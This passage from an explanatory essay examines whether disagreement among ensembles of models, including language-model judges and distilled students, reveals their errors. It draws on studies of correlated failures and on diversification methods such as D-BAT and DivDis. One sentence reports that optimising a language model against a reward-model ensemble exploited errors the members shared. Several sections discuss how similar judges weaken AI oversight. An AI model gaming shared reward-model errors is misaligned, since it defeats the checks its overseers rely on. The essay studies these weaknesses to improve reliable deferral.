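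These figures somewhat overstate the problem for voting. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs. Comparing the outputs would have caught some of those cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line.

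Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs. The mistake about straight lines caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. How often a shared mistake makes programs fail together therefore depends on the rest of their code.

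Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats this as a trade-off, since debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the engineers discard students that do badly on a held-out part of the archive. This will remove students with unusual faults, but a shared fault will go undetected if the archive contains no messages that expose it.

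The experiment has limits. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. However, the programmer with the most experience of similar systems also made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

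Engineers also can't easily establish independence by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. The clinic would need to check more than 2,000 unanimous answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that its rate of wrong unanimous answers was below the 0.14% that independence predicts. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions from one specification.

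### Spread and squared error

When the answers are numbers, there is an exact relation between disagreement and error. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), show that for any input,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread, also called the ambiguity, is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. If three students predict that a patient can safely wait 9, 10 and 11 hours, the average is 10 and the spread is 0.67.

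| Correct answer | Average squared error of the students | Spread | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20 hours | 100.67 | 0.67 | 100 |

The spread is the same in both rows because its formula doesn't include the correct answer. An engineer can therefore compute it without labels, but can't conclude from a small spread that the students are right.

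A large spread among the members' predictions is more informative than a small one. The members' average squared error equals the spread, measured as variance, plus the squared error of their average prediction, so it is always at least as large as the spread. If the predictions were 0, 10 and 20 hours, the spread would be about 67, and at least one member would have to be badly wrong whatever the correct answer was. The average prediction could still be correct, though, so even a large spread doesn't prove that the ensemble's answer needs correcting.

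Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. The spread of the networks' outputs followed the error quite closely across the inputs, but not perfectly. They also extended query by committee to numerical answers, by repeatedly requesting the label of the input with the largest spread among 800 random ones. The networks learned the function from fewer examples this way than when the examples were chosen at random. But Krogh and Vedelsby warn that if an ensemble is strongly biased, its networks compute very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

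Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about engineering models in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. They study neural networks that imitate slow simulations of airflow and car crashes. An engineer using such a network has to decide when a new design warrants running the simulator. On a set of car shapes, ensemble disagreement was generally higher where the prediction errors were larger. But they caution that members which converge to similar solutions will disagree little even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

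### Shared data, shortcuts and limits

Student models share an error most directly when they learn it from the same labels, and better students would copy a systematic mistake more reliably. Scattered label errors may do less harm, since a student that learns the general pattern can override a few bad examples.

The students also share the gaps in the archive. The engineers could give each student its own random sample, drawn with replacement, but two such samples would still have about 40% of the archive's messages in common. More importantly, no sample can include anything the archive lacks, so resampling would not help with the Fahrenheit reading.

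Students may also all rely on the same shortcut, such as the words "much better". The four programmers who compared cosines similarly used a method that was simpler than the correct one and gave the right answer on almost every test. If a shortcut is easy to learn and rarely wrong, a model trained from any seed is likely to learn it, so the few messages on which it fails have a difficulty close to 1.

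Limited capacity can cause models to share errors, and more data can make those errors harder to detect from disagreement. Suppose the correct answer to each input *x* between 0 and 1 is *x*², but the student models can represent only straight lines. The best-fitting line is *x* − 1/6, which is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. With a few noisy examples, three students trained on different samples will learn different lines. As the samples grow, all three lines approach the best one, so their disagreement shrinks toward zero while their error at each end approaches 1/6. Small students distilled from a much larger teacher could behave similarly. If they lack the capacity to learn a rare drug interaction, more training data may make them agree more closely on the wrong answer.

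### What the seed changes

Changing only the random seed produces models that make different predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights with networks taken from different points in a single training run. Networks from the same run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks from different starting weights disagreed much more, despite having similar accuracy.

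Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both changes added some diversity, but the starting weights mattered more. The differences between runs were especially useful on unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, classified photographs of house numbers, their predicted probabilities differed more between separate runs (0.384 on a measure of disagreement) than between networks from the same run (0.153).

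Separately trained networks still share many of their errors. Fort and colleagues derive how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated. Two ten-label classifiers with 90% accuracy, about that of their best CIFAR-10 networks, would disagree on 18.9% of images. In their experiments, networks trained from different starting points disagreed less often than uncorrelated networks would. Jiang and colleagues found that two copies of a network disagree about as often as one of them is wrong, which would be on about 10% of images at this accuracy. At that rate, at least half of each network's errors must fall on images that the other network also gets wrong.

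A very simple student helps explain what a seed can and cannot vary. Suppose its urgency score is

score = *a* × (number of symptoms) + *b* × (number of photographs attached)

and no message in the archive has a photograph. Training adjusts *a* until the scores fit the labels. It never changes *b*, which has no effect on any training message, so *b* keeps its random starting value. Three students that start with *b* at −2, 0 and 3 will give very different scores to the first message with a photograph. That is useful, since the archive contained no information about photographs.

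But all three students learn the same value of *a*. If the archive's labels were systematically wrong, that value would be wrong, and the students would still agree on every message without a photograph. Their disagreement about photographs would not change either, since the labels never affected *b*.

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse a much more general case. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks trained to minimise squared error, it gives a formula for the output after training:

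final output = starting output + weighted sum over training examples of (label − starting output on that example)

The weights in this sum depend on the new input and the training inputs. In the limit of infinite width, they are the same for every seed. The labels therefore contribute the same amount to every network's output, and the networks differ only because their random starting outputs differ. The spread of their outputs depends on where the training inputs lie, but replacing every label in the archive would not change it.

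In networks of finite width, the weights also vary with the seed, so the labels do have some effect on the spread. Kobayashi and colleagues show that these extra terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/width, but their experiments suggest the terms still matter at realistic sizes.

They also found that the source of the randomness affects which inputs an ensemble disagrees on. With small convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they removed the variation in starting outputs and kept only the variation in the kernel. The ensemble's AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar rose from 0.53 to 0.57, but its AUROC for detecting photographs of scenes fell from 0.81 to 0.69. An ensemble's disagreement therefore depends partly on how the engineers chose its starting weights, as well as on what the training data left undetermined.

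### Students from one base model

The simple student with photographs also shows why a shared base model can be a problem. If all three students start from a model in which *b* is 0, and training never changes *b*, they will agree on every message with a photograph. The archive contains no more information about photographs than before, but the students no longer disagree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the gap.

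Early evidence that separately trained models make the same mistakes came from reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score how good a piece of text is. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models that started from the same pretrained language model. The members had different random starting weights in their final layer and learned from different samples of the preference data. Their averaged predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which new comparisons to label, it worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a base model.

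In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models whose base models had been pretrained from different seeds. These ensembles worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the seeds for later training, and both kinds worked better than single reward models. But when they optimised a language model's outputs against the ensemble's scores, some outputs still scored well because of errors that all the members shared. Separate pretraining made the members more diverse but did not remove the effects of similar data and training methods.

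Research on the weights of trained networks offers a possible explanation. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes networks from different random starts as ending in different basins, which are regions of weights with low training error, separated by regions of high error. But runs that share the first part of their training and then see the data in different orders can end up in the same basin, where averaging the weights of two networks does not raise the error much. Students fine-tuned from one base model share a very long first part of training, so they may also stay close together, depending on how much fine-tuning changes them.

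This matters more for distilled language models than for the image classifiers that Fort and colleagues studied, because engineers rarely pretrain several language models to build an ensemble. Using base models from different developers is cheaper, but those models may have learned from much the same text.

### Larger students

Separately trained models can also disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch reported this in 2024 for ensembles of networks ranging from simple ones to large image models. He proposed that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so its output is an average, which varies less than the smaller networks' individual outputs.

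Suppose a student's prediction of a safe waiting time is the average of several independent internal estimates. Each estimate varies around 10 hours with a standard deviation of 6 hours, but the correct answer is 20 hours. If each student averages four estimates, the students' predictions have a standard deviation of 3 hours. If each averages 36, the standard deviation falls to 1 hour. In both cases the students' average prediction is still 10 hours too low, because all the estimates share that error.

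An engineer who upgrades the clinic's students may therefore see fewer deferrals because the new students are right more often, or because they agree more closely on the same wrong answers. If the engineer keeps the old disagreement threshold, the system could stop deferring some messages that the students still get wrong.

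## How often do language models agree on a wrong answer?

Public leaderboards hold many language models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can compare the models' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from Hugging Face's leaderboard and Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

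| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if each picked a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because the Helm questions have four options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have ten.

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose that, of the models that miss a question, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third. Two of these models would match 54% of the time even if they chose independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. This limits what it can show about why models agree, but a rule that defers only when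 models disagree will miss a shared error whatever its cause.

The 42% and 60% apply only to questions that both models got wrong. To find how often two models agree on a wrong answer across all inputs, an engineer has to multiply the matching rate by how often both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 5% of inputs and give the same answer on 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer for 3% of all inputs. The clinic has only two labels, so two wrong models always agree, and none of the 5% would be deferred.

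When both models were wrong, one pair on Helm chose the same answer far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An engineer who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost no protection against shared errors.

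### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. Sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture was associated with another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more.

Accuracy had a separate effect on how often models agreed on errors. On Hugging Face, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two average models. On Helm, the difference was 13.5 points, far larger than the difference associated with having the same developer. The pattern also held when 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, although the "errors" there were departures from human ratings, which are subjective.

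Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the average probability, over the questions, that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the observed pair would agree if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

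Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would be wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence.

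Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in the same group from different developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They checked whether hard questions could explain the trend, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. They regard the cause as an open question.

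### Fewer agreed errors, but a larger share that escape

As models improve, the agreed-error rate can fall while disagreement catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose the clinic replaces two students with two better ones, and they perform as follows on each 1,000 messages.

| Per 1,000 messages | Old students | New students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each student | 300 | 80 |
| Agreed errors | 100 | 45 |
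| Share of a student's errors that escape deferral | 33% | 56% |
| Messages deferred | 400 | 70 |

Each student's error rate has fallen from 30% to 8%, and the share of messages on which the students agree on a wrong label has fallen from 10% to 4.5%. The upgrade helps the clinic, since fewer wrong labels get past the rule and it makes far fewer calls to the teacher. But disagreement now exposes less than half of each student's errors, down from two thirds.

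The difference could mislead an engineer who judges the students only by the deferred messages. On those messages, each student's errors have fallen from 200 to 35, a factor of almost six, but the errors the engineer cannot see have fallen by a factor of only 2.2.

Recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. They compared five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. For two judges with the same error rate,

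share of one judge's errors that the other repeats = error rate + error correlation × (1 − error rate)

The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated by applying this formula to each group's average accuracy and correlation. RewardBench covers several kinds of task, and PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety.

| Judges and test | Accuracy | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong | Share of a judge's errors repeated |
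|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| Open-weight, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

On RewardBench, the stronger judges made far fewer shared errors, but a larger share of each judge's errors were also made by another judge. Hossain and colleagues calculate that these judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the stronger judges were somewhat more accurate but made slightly more shared errors. The samples were small, with 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF. A judge with 92% accuracy makes only 32 errors on 400 pairs, and the correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68.

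Using models from different companies made little difference here. On RewardBench, error correlations averaged 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a strong judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but at their average accuracies, the open-weight judge would still repeat about 43% of the strong judge's errors, mostly because it is wrong on a third of all pairs. The two would also disagree on about 35% of pairs, so the system would defer often.

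Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, which is the closest comparison to the clinic's students. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge therefore added little new information.

### Asking more than two models

Requiring four models to agree should let fewer errors through than requiring two. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. Each model was right on 74.5% to 81.5% of the questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 questions, compared with the five or six expected if their errors had been independent.

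That is about 30 times as many as there would be if the models erred independently, but a unanimity rule would still have been useful. Grok-3-mini, the most accurate of the four, made about 555 errors. The other three models all repeated 31% of them, and the rule would have deferred the rest because at least one model disagreed.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found by comparing pairs of models, because the 87% may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. In that case, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

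Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote among the 15 models. It got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. They conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Shared errors did limit the vote, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. But the vote also gave the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, the same weight as Gemini. Even so, it was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

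A majority vote answers every question, so its score is little help in judging deferral. All 15 models were right on 95 of the questions and all were wrong on 5. A system that answered only when all the models agreed would answer at most 100 of the 305 questions, get at most 5 of those wrong, and defer at least 205. That is probably too many deferrals for an engineer who wants to save money.

Confidence may not reveal the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. To estimate how many wrong answers would match by chance, Ding shuffled the models' wrong answers among the questions, which preserved any general preference for particular answer letters.

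| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

Both companies' models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when Ding sampled them again. GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer about 85% of the time on these questions, and the Claude models about 78%. The evidence is limited, though, because chance could explain the result for Opus, and all three comparisons use the same 46 questions and GPT-4.1 answers.

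Models also share errors when their answers are numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors in estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59. A standard formula converts such a correlation, written ρ, into an equivalent number of independent estimates:

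effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 30 estimates from different models, this gives only 1.65. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates left most of the error in place.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation could come from the events themselves. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have the same error even though neither made a mistake. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than a count of identical wrong answers.

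### Predicting which pairs will fail together

An engineer choosing two models would like to know in advance whether they share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a clue in how the models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. If two texts contain similar sequences, the program can compress them together into less space. The distance between two texts is

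distance = (size together − smaller size alone) / larger size alone

where all sizes are after compression. If one answer compresses to 400 bytes and another to 500, the distance is 0.6 if they take 700 bytes together and 0.9 if they take 850. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the bytes in each answer and measured the distances again, so that they could remove the part that reflects only which characters each model uses.

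They compared these distances with the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. To estimate chance agreement, they used the other 36 models' answers to work out how tempting each wrong option was. This is a stricter standard than random choice, but its estimate of how often both models would be wrong doesn't account for differences in question difficulty.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, average excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.22. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the uncertainty interval included zero on six.

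A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so the compression test could help an engineer choose between candidate models but not certify a pair. The test also compares models' general writing habits across many prompts. Student models trained on one teacher's labels may write very similarly or output only a label, and Tieman and Markou did not test such models.

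### When the test creates the agreement

Some apparent agreement on errors comes from how researchers run a test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, started from the idea that models fail because they lack particular pieces of knowledge. If several questions depend on the same fact, a model that lacks it should tend to miss them all, and the answers to those questions should be right or wrong together across an ensemble.

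Ali first sampled single models repeatedly. A model's knowledge doesn't change between samples, so any grouping of questions must come from something else. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, Ali detected no grouping. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass used the same seed or the same worked examples. With a shared seed, the random numbers that make a model more likely to answer B on one question can do the same on many others.

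Ali then gave 24 models 500 questions from MMLU and moved the options to different letters. Beyond the effect of overall skill, the strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. Much of this grouping came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions, the remaining excess was barely significant and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

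Preferences for certain answer letters could therefore inflate agreement on multiple-choice tests. The clinic's students would not have these preferences because they don't choose between lettered options. Ding also found that shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% on 48 questions, though the margins of error were wide.

But Ali's result doesn't show that models err independently. Ali tested for structure beyond a baseline that already allows some questions to be harder than others for every model, and Eckhardt and Lee showed with their model of difficulty that this variation is enough to produce many shared errors. Comparing models was still useful in these experiments, since agreement with two larger models identified Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

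Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors. If the key lists B but the correct answer is D, every model that answers D appears to have made the same mistake. This distorts the results most for accurate models, because they make few real errors. Suppose two judges choose between two responses and each errs independently on 5% of pairs. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, the judges' errors will appear correlated at 0.33. For two judges that each err independently on 34% of pairs, the same key would produce a correlation of only 0.01.

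Flawed answer keys could therefore be part of the reason shared errors rise with accuracy. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran the test on their open-weight judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so it is weak evidence about the judges with 92% accuracy.

Several of the other tests contain questionable items:

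- One of the 46 science questions lists B as correct, while all four of Ding's models answer D.
- The five Colombian questions that every model missed include one about a document the models did not receive and one on which legal doctrine is contested.
- A single question about each writing system, whether people used it for religion, accounts for 43.6% of the unanimous errors that Fukui found. Fukui accepts that historians could reasonably disagree about the answers.

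These flaws don't fully explain why models agree on wrong answers. Fukui's four models still gave the same wrong answer to 97 of the 2,700 questions that weren't about religion. Independent errors at the models' overall error rates would have produced about five such cases. For the Fermi estimates, an audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

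## Can students be made to disagree where they would share a mistake?

Engineers can train students to disagree more often, but the extra disagreement is useful only on inputs where the students would otherwise share a mistake. They aim to keep every student accurate on the labelled archive while making the students differ on inputs whose labels the archive doesn't determine. They don't know in advance which inputs those are, so every method depends on a guess.

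### Different samples, architectures and base models

The mildest methods vary what goes into training each student, such as its data or random seed, without changing the training objective. Training students on separate samples of the archive adds little disagreement beyond what different seeds already produce.

Using different architectures helps slightly. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built over 1,000 ensembles, most with four members, from a pool of 304 image classifiers. When the members were equally good on average, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles with a single architecture. Using stronger members helped far more, even though strong networks made nearly the same predictions.

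These comparisons scored the ensemble's averaged prediction, but deferral depends on whether the students disagree when they are wrong. Stronger students can make fewer errors while a larger share of those errors escapes deferral. Using different base models probably produces more useful disagreement than using different seeds, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained reward models made better ensembles. But even models from different companies can share many errors.

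### Spread on inputs far from the data

A small ensemble may agree on an unfamiliar input by chance. To prevent this, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, add a reward for spread:

objective = average training loss − γ × average variance of the students' predictions on random inputs

They draw the random inputs evenly from all possible inputs, because they don't know which unfamiliar ones will arrive. They recommend the largest γ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out data. On tasks with numerical answers, including 38 datasets on how proteins bind to DNA, they report better predictions and uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs, with no loss on familiar ones.

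The method suits inputs made up of a few measurements. But a random input to the clinic's students would be a string of unrelated words, and the students could learn to disagree on those while still agreeing on real messages.

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, need no extra inputs. They push each network's weights away from zero, but only while its training loss is at or below a threshold. A weight that strongly affects the training predictions can't grow far before the loss rises, so the largest weights end up on features that are nearly absent from the training data. For a linear model, they derive how much each weight will vary between members:

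variance of a weight = max(*c* / *s*² − *w*², 0)

Here *s* is the feature's typical size in the training data, *w* is the weight that fits the data, and *c* grows with the permitted training loss. Suppose *c* is 0.01. A rare feature with *s* = 0.01 and *w* = 0 gets a variance of 100, while a common one with *s* = 1 and *w* = 0.5 gets none. This would help with the first message with a photograph attached, if almost no messages in the archive had one. It may not help with the Fahrenheit reading, because the students already give temperature a large weight and would all extend the same rule too far.

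The method also relies on random starting weights. If three students start from one base model that gives photographs a slightly positive weight, the push will increase that weight in all three, and they will agree more confidently than before. De Mathelin and colleagues never saw their networks converge like this, but their explanation depends on random starting weights.

### Disagreement on real unlabelled inputs

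A stronger approach uses unlabelled inputs from the setting where the students will be used. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the animal's shape and the background predict the label equally well. If the background is easier to learn, every member of an ordinary ensemble may rely on it and so label a cow on sand as a camel.

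Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT. They train a first student as usual, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled photographs. With two labels, the second student minimises

loss = average training loss + α × average of −ln(*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The second average covers the unlabelled photographs. *p* and *q* are the first and second students' probabilities of "cow", and α sets the weight of the penalty. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the students would give different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities.

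Suppose the first student has learned to identify cows by the background, so it gives a cow on sand a 0.1 probability of being a cow. If the second student has learned the same rule, it also gives 0.1, and the penalty is 1.71. If the second student has learned the animal's shape instead, it gives 0.9, and the penalty is 0.20. Both rules fit the training photographs, so the penalty pushes the second student towards using shape. The two students then disagree about the cow on sand, and the system defers it.

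Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several output layers, or heads, on one shared network, and each head acts as a student. They point out that a student could disagree with another on every unlabelled photograph by reversing its answers, while still looking only at the background. DivDis therefore trains the heads to be statistically independent, so that one head's label carries no information about the other's. Its loss adds two terms to the usual training loss:

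- The mutual information between the two heads' labels across the unlabelled photographs, which is zero if they are independent.
- A penalty that keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to a chosen mix, so that a head can't call everything a cow.

Which method works better depends on the unlabelled photographs. The table gives the disagreement penalties when both students are 90% confident and the first has learned the background. An even mix contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A "swapped" set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass.

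| Second student's answers | D-BAT, even mix | DivDis, even mix | D-BAT, swapped | DivDis, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 1.71 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Follow the shape | 0.96 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Reverse the first student's | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On an even mix, DivDis favours shape, but D-BAT favours reversed answers. A student could reverse its answers and still fit the training labels if it could distinguish the two sets of photographs, perhaps because they came from different cameras. When all the backgrounds are swapped, D-BAT favours shape, while DivDis penalises all three options equally.

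*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the performance of two diversification methods, D-BAT and DivDis, depends on the mix of unlabelled images. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training. D-BAT did best when the digit was misleading in all of the unlabelled images, and DivDis did best when it was misleading in half of them. With other mixes, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods approached chance when the digit was almost never misleading.

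The clinic is probably in that last situation. It receives 1,000 unlabelled messages a day, but most of them follow the same patterns as the archive. If a shortcut gives the right label on 98% of them, a second student with the correct rule would lower D-BAT's average penalty only from 1.71 to 1.68. The engineers would first have to collect unusual messages, perhaps with a novelty score, so that the shortcut fails more often in the unlabelled set.

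### How well disagreement training works

With suitable unlabelled data, the gains can be large. Pagliardini and colleagues trained students on digits whose colour always matched their shape, then tested them on digits with random colours. An ordinary student got 12.3% right, and the better of two D-BAT students got 90.2%. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%. Accuracy rose only to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images.

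Lee and colleagues tested pairs of students on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, DivDis got 82.4% right and an ordinary ensemble got 34.8%. Using a few labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, so probably neither member had learned to rely on the bird.

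Most of these figures show accuracy after someone has picked the better student. A deferral system doesn't need to pick, because it can send the input to the teacher when the students disagree. But the figures don't show how many calls to the teacher that would take.

Another experiment by Pagliardini and colleagues is closer to deferral. They trained four-model ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on photographs from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble often gave a label more than 90% probability, while the D-BAT ensemble mostly stayed below 70%. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, the D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (91.2% compared with 92%).

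Engineers can also use forced disagreement to monitor incoming data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test for harmful shift that uses classifiers trained to fit known data while disagreeing on inputs that may have shifted. The clinic could run this test on each month's messages without changing the students that answer them.

### Students trained for different shifts

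A recent method, from Wang, Faza and colleagues' *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), needs no unlabelled inputs. It trains each student for a different assumed shift between the training data and later inputs. One student learns from every example in a batch. Another learns only from the half with the highest loss, as if hard examples would become more common. The remaining students use shares spaced evenly between these two.

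For a new input, the method takes the lowest and highest probability that any student gives each label. The credal set contains every probability distribution over the labels that stays within those ranges, and the disagreement score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. If three students give the message about bleeding gums probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being urgent, the range is 0.1 to 0.9. The entropy then varies from 0.325 to 0.693, so the score is 0.368. If all three instead give 0.633, the average of those probabilities, the score is zero.

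Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 on CIFAR-10 and measured how well their scores picked out unfamiliar photographs.

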